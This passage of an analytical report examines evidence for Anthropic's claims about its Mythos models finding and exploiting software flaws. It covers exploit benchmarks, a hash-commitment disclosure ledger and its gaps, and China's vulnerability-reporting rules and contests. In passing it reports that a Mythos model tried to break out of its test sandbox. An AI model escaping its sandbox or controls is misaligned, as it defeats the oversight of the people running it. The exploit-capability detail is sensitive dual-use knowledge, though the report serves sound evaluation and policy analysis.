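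The claim of thousands of flaws still holds. If the rate from the May reviews applies to all 6,202 findings, nearly 3,900 of them are flaws of high or critical severity. If the maintainers' ratings are typical and nine in ten findings are real, the number is still about 3,000. The claim of more than a thousand critical flaws has less support, because both later checks count critical and high-severity flaws together.

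### The skeptics' case

Anthropic's critics also pointed out that few of the flaws had been fixed. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Bruce Schneier found this suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he called Glasswing a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

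In its May update, Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number: most of the 90-day disclosure periods had not ended, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason was weaker by November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes and 442 CVE records attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all records published that year.

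A low number of fixes reflects the supply of maintainers more than the model's ability, because a flaw is just as real before anyone repairs it. But under coordinated disclosure, slow repairs also delay publication of the evidence. Until the patches arrived, skeptics could not tell whether the many claimed flaws were serious or doubtful, and Anthropic could not show them.

Martindale makes some fair points about severity. Anthropic described one of its main examples, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, as difficult to exploit. His claim that the model could not exploit the flaws it found in Linux is only partly right. The model failed to break into a Linux machine from outside, even after several thousand scans, but it did produce nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

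He also argues that the announcement was a sales pitch to large companies and governments. Anthropic certainly stood to gain from it. Keeping the model off the market is only weak evidence, by Spence's standard, that Anthropic was interested in more than sales, because a company bluffing about a mediocre model would lose less revenue by withholding it than a company with a brilliant one.

Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies, including some of its competitors. These companies have excellent security staff who would have noticed quickly if the model did not work.

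### Firefox's 271 bugs and curl's one

Mozilla gave the most detailed account of using the model. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

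A count of CVE records would miss nearly all of these bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs its own team finds into shared CVE records, and three records cover the 271 bugs along with 45 others. Some browser makers create no records at all for bugs they find themselves. The small number of CVE records attributed to Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that the model found little.

The 180 high ratings also need careful reading, because Mozilla gives this rating to certain kinds of memory errors without trying to build an exploit. It assumes that a determined attacker might be able to build one. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, which runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker needs further flaws to escape the sandbox.

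Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would, including one on a 20-year-old bug, so that outsiders could judge their quality. Mozilla's team also described seeing in its logs that the model repeatedly tried a way out of the sandbox that human researchers had used in the past. Each attempt failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser. Companies rarely publish failures like these, which show how good a program's defenses are and don't appear in a list of flaws.

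It's harder to say how much of Mozilla's success was due to the new model, because Mozilla also changed how it searched for bugs. Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The earlier bugs came from a batch that Anthropic's staff had sent over two weeks. Mozilla then built its own system, which searched many files in parallel and removed duplicates, and had already found many more bugs with Opus 4.6 before switching models. Mozilla says that better models improved every stage of the work, but it has not published a test of both models on the same code with the same budget.

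Stenberg had a very different experience with curl. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and he signed a contract but never got access. Somebody else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on May 6. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", although he allowed that the model might do better on other software.

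Curl still had many flaws left to find after the Mythos scan, although some people took the result to mean that there were almost none. By late May, Stenberg's team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for the next release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for October, including one rated high, a rating only two curl flaws had received since 2021. The project had published 188 vulnerabilities when he wrote about the scan, and the October release brought the total to about 237. The scan had found one of the roughly 49 added in that period. Some of the others may have been in code written after May, but most probably were not.

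The curl result is therefore weak evidence that earlier tools had left nothing for Mythos to find, and better evidence that one scan can miss a lot. The result of a single scan depends as much on how much effort went into it as on the model. Stenberg does not report what the scan cost or how many times the model ran, and Anthropic needed about 1,000 runs to get its results on OpenBSD.

### Finding a flaw and using it

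The strongest evidence of Mythos Preview's cyber capability concerns exploits. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills, and a model can be good at only one of them. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since patched. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not different flaws. The test imitated one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defenses, so the exploits would not have been enough to take over a real Firefox user's computer.

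Academic researchers then released two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. ExploitBench consists of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives the faulty program and the fix, and an automated grader scores how far its exploit gets. ExploitGym gives the model two hours for each of 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software, with some standard defenses switched off. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts.

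The table also includes an older Anthropic test in which each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and tried to cause the worst crash it could.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: less serious crashes | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs: full control of the program's execution | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox: successful exploit attempts | 2 | 181 |
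| ExploitBench: flaws used to run the attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: intended flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the less serious crashes as Opus 4.6 in the test on open-source programs, but it did at least ten times as well in the exploit tests. ExploitBench shows the same pattern within a single test, since every model could trigger the flaws but most got little further.

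All the flaws in the Firefox test and the two academic tests were already known, so a model might have read about some of them in its training data. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview referred to published instructions in a few Linux cases. But published material can't explain all of the model's results. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, reports that for one V8 flaw, the model carried out an unpublished plan that he and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

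Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion from wider evidence in its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI found that some skeptics who thought the two models were equal had relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests that both models nearly maxed out.

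Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. It found that serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organizations exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic was giving Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in credits, so they were searching far more than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, though Garrity's later figures cast doubt on the severity judgments.

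Disclosed vulnerabilities mostly show how well a model finds flaws, where Mythos Preview's lead was smaller and less certain. Its lead was largest in building exploits, but Anthropic could not responsibly publish exploits for unpatched software, which leaves a gap in the public evidence. Carlini and colleagues described one zero-day exploit in full, for a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, that gave an attacker complete control of certain servers. They say they could discuss only the simplest exploits.

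Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and that building exploits takes human experts a lot of time. A model that does this work quickly could let attackers exploit many more known flaws.

### Who could look inside Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave many qualified judges access to the model, but its original terms required them to keep their findings inside the program. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that participants had pushed for this rule because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. The rule also weakened the best argument against the skeptics, because a competitor that found the model disappointing could not have published its findings to prove it.

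Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, amid criticism that they put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Around the same time, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks. Under the new terms, participants could share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual disclosure rules.

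Participants could also choose not to publish their findings. A security company has a reason to publish impressive results, while a bank that has just found hundreds of holes in its own systems has a reason not to. The published findings are therefore a biased sample, and the direction of the bias is unclear. Anthropic reported that participants had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, accounted for 400 of these and found 2,000 bugs in all. Much of the code belongs to the participants and is not public, so outsiders can't check these totals the way they can check a flaw in OpenBSD.

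The British government's AI Security Institute, which unlike Anthropic had no product to sell, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier models and reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts at a simulation called Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed. These simulations test whether a model can work its way through a network. Since they don't measure how many unknown flaws it can find in well-tested software, they support the claim that the model is dangerous more than the claim that it found thousands of flaws.

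Few other foreign governments had this access. Just Security reports that European allies felt sidelined and that the Trump administration was said to be resisting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organizations. Governments without access had to judge the model from Anthropic's announcements, the British tests and whatever patches appeared.

### The models that followed

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on June 9, but without the hacking ability that had caused alarm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8. Selected users got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers could use the new model for most other tasks,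 but they could not use it to check Anthropic's claims about its hacking ability.

The company then began to offer some of the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, or use it through other companies' security products. This is safer than direct access because customers who receive only a patch or an alert can't easily use the model for attacks. But they can judge only the finished result, and they learn little about how many attempts failed.

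In October, Anthropic vetted more security teams and gave them access with reduced safeguards. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by then, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The public version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

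That same month, curl provided another small test. Its maintainers had joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, and on November 5 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

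Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. His team had also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the share it confirmed. Anthropic had not presented the reported flaws as a serious danger, rating 44 of the 45 as low severity and the other as medium. Stenberg does not know which model the scanner uses or how thoroughly it searched, so the result can't be taken as a measure of Mythos 5.2.

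## Anthropic's ledger of hashed findings

A company that has found thousands of unpatched flaws can't describe them without helping attackers, but until it does, skeptics have only its word that they exist. Anthropic's partial answer is the hash commitment, a short code computed from a report that keeps the report secret but lets others check later that it hasn't been changed. The company published 15 of these codes in April 2026, and by November 2 its public ledger listed 7,349 (Anthropic, 2026).

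### Sealing a report in five steps

Suppose that in March someone finds the flaw in Quire, the invented program that unpacks documents. The patch won't be ready until June, but the finder wants to be able to prove later that they knew about the flaw in March.

1. The finder writes a report. To keep the arithmetic short, this one is a single word, UNPACK, the name of the faulty function.
2. The finder computes a code from the report with a public recipe. Each letter counts as its place in the alphabet, from A = 1 to Z = 26. Starting from 0, the finder multiplies the running total by 31, adds the next letter and keeps the last four digits. The totals are 21, 665, 631, 9562, 6425 and finally 9186.
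3. In March, the finder publishes 9186 and nothing else.
4. In June, after the patch, the finder publishes the report.
5. Anyone can now run the recipe on UNPACK, get 9186 and compare it with the number from March. If the finder had changed the report to UNPICK, the result would be 6874.

This recipe is far too weak for real use. It has only 10,000 possible codes, so an attacker could try every likely function name in March and see which ones give 9186. A dishonest finder could also prepare two reports with the same code and choose between them in June. UNUBFB, for example, also gives 9186.

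Real hash functions such as SHA-3 have far more possible codes. The shorter of the two versions Anthropic uses has 2²²⁴, a 68-digit number. To keep the report secret, Carlini and colleagues rely on the difficulty of recovering a document from its hash. It must also be impractical to find any two documents with the same hash, or a finder could prepare two reports that match one hash. Nobody has publicly shown how to find such a pair for SHA-3. Even with a perfect hash function, an attacker could guess a one-word report, but real reports contain too much detail to guess.

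### The April hashes and the ledger

The April announcement of Mythos Preview lists 15 hashes, seven of written reports and eight of proofs of concept. The flaws are in web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and a program that runs virtual machines. Three flaws apparently have one hash for the report and another for the proof of concept, so the 15 hashes represent about a dozen discoveries. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw, which allows 90 days for a patch and 45 more for users to install it. The post doesn't give the reporting dates, so outsiders can't work out when each document is due.

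The ledger opened on May 22 and covers far more findings. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the ledger had 1,611 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a report in a fixed format, with the fields in a set order and no optional spaces, because one extra space would change the hash. The fields include the project, the affected version, the flaw's location in the code, a description, steps for reproducing the flaw and the severity ratings. Anthropic leaves a field empty if it doesn't know the information when it computes the hash or chooses not to commit to it.

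The report includes only a hash of the proof of concept, so a reader who opens an entry can verify the text but needs the separate file to verify the proof of concept. The April hashes cover different documents and use a different version of SHA-3, so nobody can match them to ledger entries by comparing hashes.

Anthropic reveals more about a finding as it moves toward publication.

| Point in the process | What the public can see |
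|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows | Hash and commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, discovery date and severity ratings |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project, type of flaw and normally the full report |
| Withdrawn or marked as a duplicate before publication | Hash, commitment date and the mark |
| Withdrawn after publication | Normally everything already published, with the date and any recorded reason |

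Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. It sometimes withdraws a published report and withholds the text, but the hash and the finding's identifier stay listed.

### What an unopened hash is worth

Until the file behind it is revealed, a hash is almost no evidence that anyone found a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A weak finder could hash 7,349 files, each containing only a serial number, and publish a list as long as Anthropic's within seconds. Bruce Schneier complained on his blog, Schneier on Security, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and such a list would give him no reason to change his mind.

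A company that published hashes without real findings would suffer for it only later, when a deadline passed and it had no report to publish. In Fearon's account of threats, publishing hashes is therefore closer to tying one's hands than to making a sacrifice up front. The hashes make it easier for others to notice if Anthropic fails to deliver, but this puts pressure on the company only if someone keeps count and the deadlines are firm.

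When Anthropic opens an entry, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the report hasn't changed since the hash became public. They can also test the flaw in the old version of the software. But a matching hash doesn't show which model found the flaw, how much people helped, or whether somebody else already knew about it.

The commitment dates are less reliable than the hashes. In May, Anthropic (2026) presented the ledger as a way to prove both that a finding existed and when the company had committed to it. In its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. But Garrity found in September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so a hash dated June might not have become public until the end of August. By November, Anthropic had acknowledged that the commitment dates came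 from its own records and could be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

Outsiders can trust a hash only from the day when someone other than Anthropic could have saved it. Coopersmith's message shows how many entries the ledger had on May 23, but he did not copy the hashes, so it can't show whether a particular one was there. A saved copy of the whole ledger would show that. Anthropic has made later checks easier by publishing, with each update, a single hash of all the data behind the page. If a few archives store that hash, outsiders could prove it if Anthropic later changed any entry in that update. Anthropic could also send the hash to an independent timestamping service, which would sign it together with the time it arrived.

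### Choosing which reports to open

A finder could also mislead people with genuine commitments. It could seal 1,000 reports, only 50 of which describe real flaws, and open just those 50. Someone who sees only the opened reports would think the finder was always right. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes is a good defense against this, because readers can count the 950 unopened hashes.

Outsiders can't see why an entry stayed closed, though. According to VulnCheck, by November Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and marked about 1,654 as duplicates, together about 28 percent of the ledger. Many of the withdrawals may be harmless. For instance, editing a sealed report changes its hash, so Anthropic withdraws the old entry. But when Anthropic withdraws an entry before publication, the public sees no reason and can't tell a corrected typo from a false alarm. Anthropic could safely publish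 the reports it withdraws as false alarms, because attackers can't use a flaw that doesn't exist.

The duplicate count was two in September. Anthropic then discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated others of its own. Its earlier totals had therefore been too high, and some maintainers had probably received reports of the same flaw more than once. Three totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell from October to November. Anthropic explained why, and the duplicate entries remain in the ledger, where anyone can count them.

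Selection can also happen before a finding gets a hash, and the severity ratings suggest that it did. By November, outside firms had reviewed 1,430 of the ledger's findings that the model rated high or critical, and they gave 96 percent of them one of those two ratings. In May the figure for reviewed findings was 62 percent, or 69 percent without the false alarms. The model may have become better at judging severity, but the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to serious ones. Findings that a firm has downgraded are therefore less likely to be in the ledger.

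A random audit would be much better evidence than the reports Anthropic has opened so far. An auditor trusted by both sides could pick 50 unopened entries at random and ask to read the reports. Because the hashes already fix the contents, Anthropic couldn't improve the reports after learning which ones it had to show. If all 50 described real flaws, outsiders could be 95 percent confident that at least 94 percent of the unopened entries did too. The audit wouldn't harm the maintainers as long as the auditor kept the reports secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle let the auditor check the reports without reading them.

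### From candidate to patch

Anthropic publishes its totals on a dashboard next to the ledger. They cover open-source software and fall steeply from the first stage to the last.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
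| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories (May) or identifiers (November) | 88 | 733 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced. The number in the first row therefore depends on how much code Anthropic searched and how readily its models flagged possible flaws. Outsiders can't check that number because most candidates have no hash.

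The share of findings that the firms confirmed, a measure of accuracy, rose from 90.8 percent in May to 94.2 percent in November. The rise made VulnCheck wonder how Anthropic was treating duplicates and withdrawn findings. Anthropic's definition of a correct finding includes real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, as well as duplicates, so the 6,009 confirmed findings may include the same flaw more than once.

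The definition doesn't explain everything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by August 26 the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By November that number had fallen to 367. Reviewing more findings could not by itself have lowered it, so Anthropic must have reclassified some of the 432 or stopped counting them. It may have had good reasons, but part of the improvement in accuracy since August comes from this change in counting.

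The number of reports to maintainers measures something else, because Anthropic sent 63 percent of them without going through the outside firms. In May, Anthropic said it sent these direct reports at the maintainers' request. By November it gave such requests as only one of the reasons, and it warned that direct reports may contain false alarms. Anthropic's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still states that a human researcher has "generally" confirmed each finding the company sends. Anthropic's own staff may have checked many of the direct reports, but outsiders have no figure for how many.

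An acknowledgment means only that a maintainer replied. The share of reports with a reply fell from 91 percent to 71 percent, probably in part because maintainers were overloaded. Some of the November reports were also only days old, so maintainers had had little time to reply.

A patch is better evidence than the firms' confirmations, because a maintainer has to understand a problem to fix it. Anthropic also considers patches a more reliable measure of impact, although they take much longer to arrive. The patched share of reported flaws rose from 6 to 12 percent.

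The identifiers are a poor way to count flaws. The 733 consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories (notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub), and one flaw can have both. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, one flaw has two CVE numbers, and one GitHub advisory covers three flaws. The eightfold rise from May to November also exaggerates the progress, because the May figure included only patched flaws and the November figure includes identifiers for unpatched ones too.

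### More findings than people can read

Between May 22 and August 26, the models added about 33 candidates a day, and the outside firms reviewed about 32. Between August 26 and November 2, the models added about 174 a day, but the total reviewed by the firms grew by only about 20 a day. Anthropic's recount may have lowered the firms' figure, but the gap is far too wide for the recount to explain.

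In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its remaining candidates at its pace until then. At the average pace from May to November, it would need about four years. The real backlog is smaller because many candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates, but the models are adding to it much faster than people are clearing it.

The lower half of the table is therefore weak evidence about the models. If Anthropic hired twice as many reviewers, it could probably report more flaws with the same models.

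The backlog also means that Anthropic holds a large stock of zero-days, flaws that it and its contractors know about but the maintainers don't. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November but had sent maintainers only 1,862. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, and some had already been reported by somebody else or by Anthropic directly. But the company acknowledges that many are real flaws that it hasn't reported because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic has no plan to exploit them, but someone who stole the list could.

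### VulnCheck's complaints and the November ledger

Garrity examined the ledger in June, almost three weeks after it opened, and found much to criticize. By November, Anthropic had dealt with some of his complaints.

| Complaint in June | Situation in November | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| The FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing | Listed with its CVE number | Yes |
| No updates since the launch | Updates on August 26, October 2 and November 2 | Mostly |
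| CVE numbers for only 14 of 27 fixed flaws | About 95 CVE records listed, including one that Garrity had found missing | At least partly |
| 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, 88 advisories on the dashboard | 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, 629 patches on the dashboard | No |
| 10 findings past the 90-day deadline and 168 close to it | Serious findings still past the deadline | No |
| Some patches were older than Anthropic's reports | 18 such cases by September | Partly explained |
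| No basis given for the severity ratings | Still none | No |

The ledger left out the FreeBSD flaw, which was embarrassing because it was the only flaw listed with a CVE number in the April announcement. Anthropic could correct this by adding one line.

The mismatch between patches and fixed entries is more serious. In late August, Anthropic counted 421 patched flaws but marked only 202 as fixed in the ledger. By November, the number of patches had grown by 208 and the number of fixed entries by 15. Anthropic's policy was to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so some gap is normal, but that wait should have ended by mid-October for all 421. Anthropic may have extended it for many flaws, or may not have updated the entries. Either way, outsiders can't look up most of the patches Anthropic counts.

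A patch that predates Anthropic's report doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because the maintainer or another finder may have discovered the flaw first, as AISLE did with one of the OpenSSL flaws. Garrity's June example was a flaw in Temporal, a program that manages long-running tasks for other software. If Anthropic had published a hash before such a patch appeared, it could now prove that it found the flaw without help from the patch. It usually publishes its batches too late for that, and its own commitment dates can't prove this either. Anthropic defines a flaw as patched only if the fix came after its report, so these cases shouldn't add to the 629.

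Garrity also wanted the reasoning behind the severity ratings. The usual rating method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), calculates a score from separate judgments, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Anthropic's list of fields in a sealed report includes the ratings but not these judgments. When the model's rating differs from a maintainer's, outsiders can't tell which judgment caused the difference.

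### Shorter deadlines and overdue reports

In June, Garrity wondered whether Anthropic would keep to its own deadlines. On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still secret more than 90 days after it had reported them. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and promised to publish the reports starting January 1, 2027.

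Anthropic did not say how many reports were overdue. All 1,596 findings it had reported by May 22 had reached the 90-day mark by August 20, and in November the ledger still listed only 217 findings as fixed. Duplicates and withdrawals account for some of the difference, but there could still be hundreds of overdue reports.

The same announcement shortened the deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic will disclose high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, instead of 90. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same.

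The reason Anthropic gives is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, and it no longer expects a reported flaw to stay secret for 90 days. Models can also help write fixes, so maintainers may need less time for each one, though someone still has to check the result.

The change lets outsiders check Anthropic's claims much sooner. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw on the last day of the new deadline, the full report should be public after about 60 days, compared with 135 under the old rules. The change also means that more flaws will become public before maintainers who are already behind have patched them.

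The exceptions could weaken the new rules considerably. Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, and it will negotiate separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. The new deadlines also don't apply to AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. If they include most of the reports Anthropic sends directly, and the mix of reports stays as it was in November, the new deadlines will cover little more than a third of all reports.

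Zorz also observes that the overdue flaws are already past a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic missed the old deadlines because it did not enforce them, and shortening them doesn't change that. The first deadline for serious flaws under the new policy is January 31, 2027, and anyone who has saved copies of the ledger can check whether Anthropic opens the entries on time.

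## 360 Digital Security, the Tianfu Cup and China's reporting rules

Chinese policymakers began following DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge when the agency announced it in 2014. The day after Mayhem won the final in 2016, its makers entered it in a tournament against 14 human teams. Mayhem lost to all of them, but it led some for the first ten hours. Cary (2021) reports in *Robot Hacking Games* that Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's industry ministry, called this brief lead the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol a few months before the tournament. In an influential 2017 article, Xu urged China to speed up work on its own attack and defense robots.

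China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan late that year. A bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, supervised the event with the internet regulator and the education ministry. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, including a finalist from DARPA's contest, and a team from a Chinese military university won. Teams copied the colored lights on DARPA's server racks, and another Chinese team reportedly just submitted code that a contestant in the American event had published.

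By 2021 China had held at least seven such contests, and the military had begun running some. First prize was only about $50,000, but Cary argues that companies and universities took part because the Communist Party expected them to. DARPA meanwhile split its research among smaller programs and held no comparable public contest until the AI Cyber Challenge.

In Spence's account, the receiver learns from a signal how good the sender is. China also learned from the Cyber Grand Challenge that a machine could find, exploit and repair flaws on its own, which helps a country decide whether to build one. Cary found in 2021 that nobody had yet turned the separate techniques into a complete working tool, so the Chinese contests were better evidence of ambition than of ability.

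### Keeping flaws at home

Chinese hackers used to demonstrate their skill at Pwn2Own, an international contest where participants break into current products on the spot and the organizers report the flaws to the products' makers. A team from 360, a large Beijing security company then known as Qihoo 360, broke into Internet Explorer, Chrome and Adobe Flash there between 2015 and 2017, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. In 2017 the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, publicly objected to sharing such discoveries abroad because he thought they were strategic assets that should stay in China.

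The government adopted a similar policy in June 2018. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) describes a notice that told hackers to apply to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, before traveling to foreign contests. It also required contestants in China to disclose the flaws they found to "public security and other relevant departments". Chinese teams stopped appearing at Pwn2Own, and that November the Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu as a domestic alternative. The notice also banned large prizes, but the Tianfu Cup ignored the ban. Its contestants won $1.9 million in 2021, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*.

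In 2021, new regulations extended the collection of flaws from contests to industry. Makers of software or network products must report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The regulations also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to people or organizations abroad other than the product's maker.

Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds the flaw in Quire, the invented program that unpacks documents, and Quire's maintainers are abroad. What outsiders learn depends on whom the researcher tells.

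| Route | Who gets the details | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own, before 2018 | Organizers and maintainers | Winner, target, prize and later the patch |
| Tianfu Cup, 2018 to 2021 | Chinese authorities | Winner, target and prize, and a patch if the maintainers hear of the flaw |
| Tianfu Cup, 2026 | Ministry of Public Security | List of possible targets |
| Direct report to the maintainers | Maintainers, and probably Chinese authorities | Patch and usually a credit |

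Because direct reports remain legal, some public evidence is still available. After 2018, 360's team concentrated on Microsoft's products, and by 2020 it was by far the largest Chinese contributor to Microsoft's bug bounties. But nearly 70 percent of its submissions came from one researcher, Yuki Chen, and another Chinese company later overtook 360. This record is therefore a better guide to Chen's skill than to the company's. Chinese names still appear on foreign advisories, and a team at Tencent was among the six parties that reported the same OpenSSL flaw in early 2026.

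However, the flaws reported to foreign makers may be unrepresentative. An agency that hears of a flaw early can use it before the maker repairs it, so it has a reason to discourage researchers from reporting the best ones. Cary cites an MIT Technology Review investigation which found that the Chinese government quickly used techniques from hacking contests for surveillance in Xinjiang. If agencies do hold back the best flaws, Microsoft's credits understate Chinese researchers' ability, and outsiders cannot measure by how much.

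China's rules discourage companies from publicly disclosing the flaws they find, however good they are at finding them. Milgrom's skeptical buyer therefore could not safely assume that a Chinese company that shows no flaws has found none.

### A contest without results

The Tianfu Cup returned on January 29 and 30, 2026, after two years without a contest, and the Ministry of Public Security now organizes it. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that a post about it on X soon disappeared and that the official website blocked visitors from outside China, then went offline after the event. Possible targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11, Chrome and Safari. The prize pool was 1 million yuan, or about $140,000, less than a tenth of what contestants had won in 2021. The organizers published no results.

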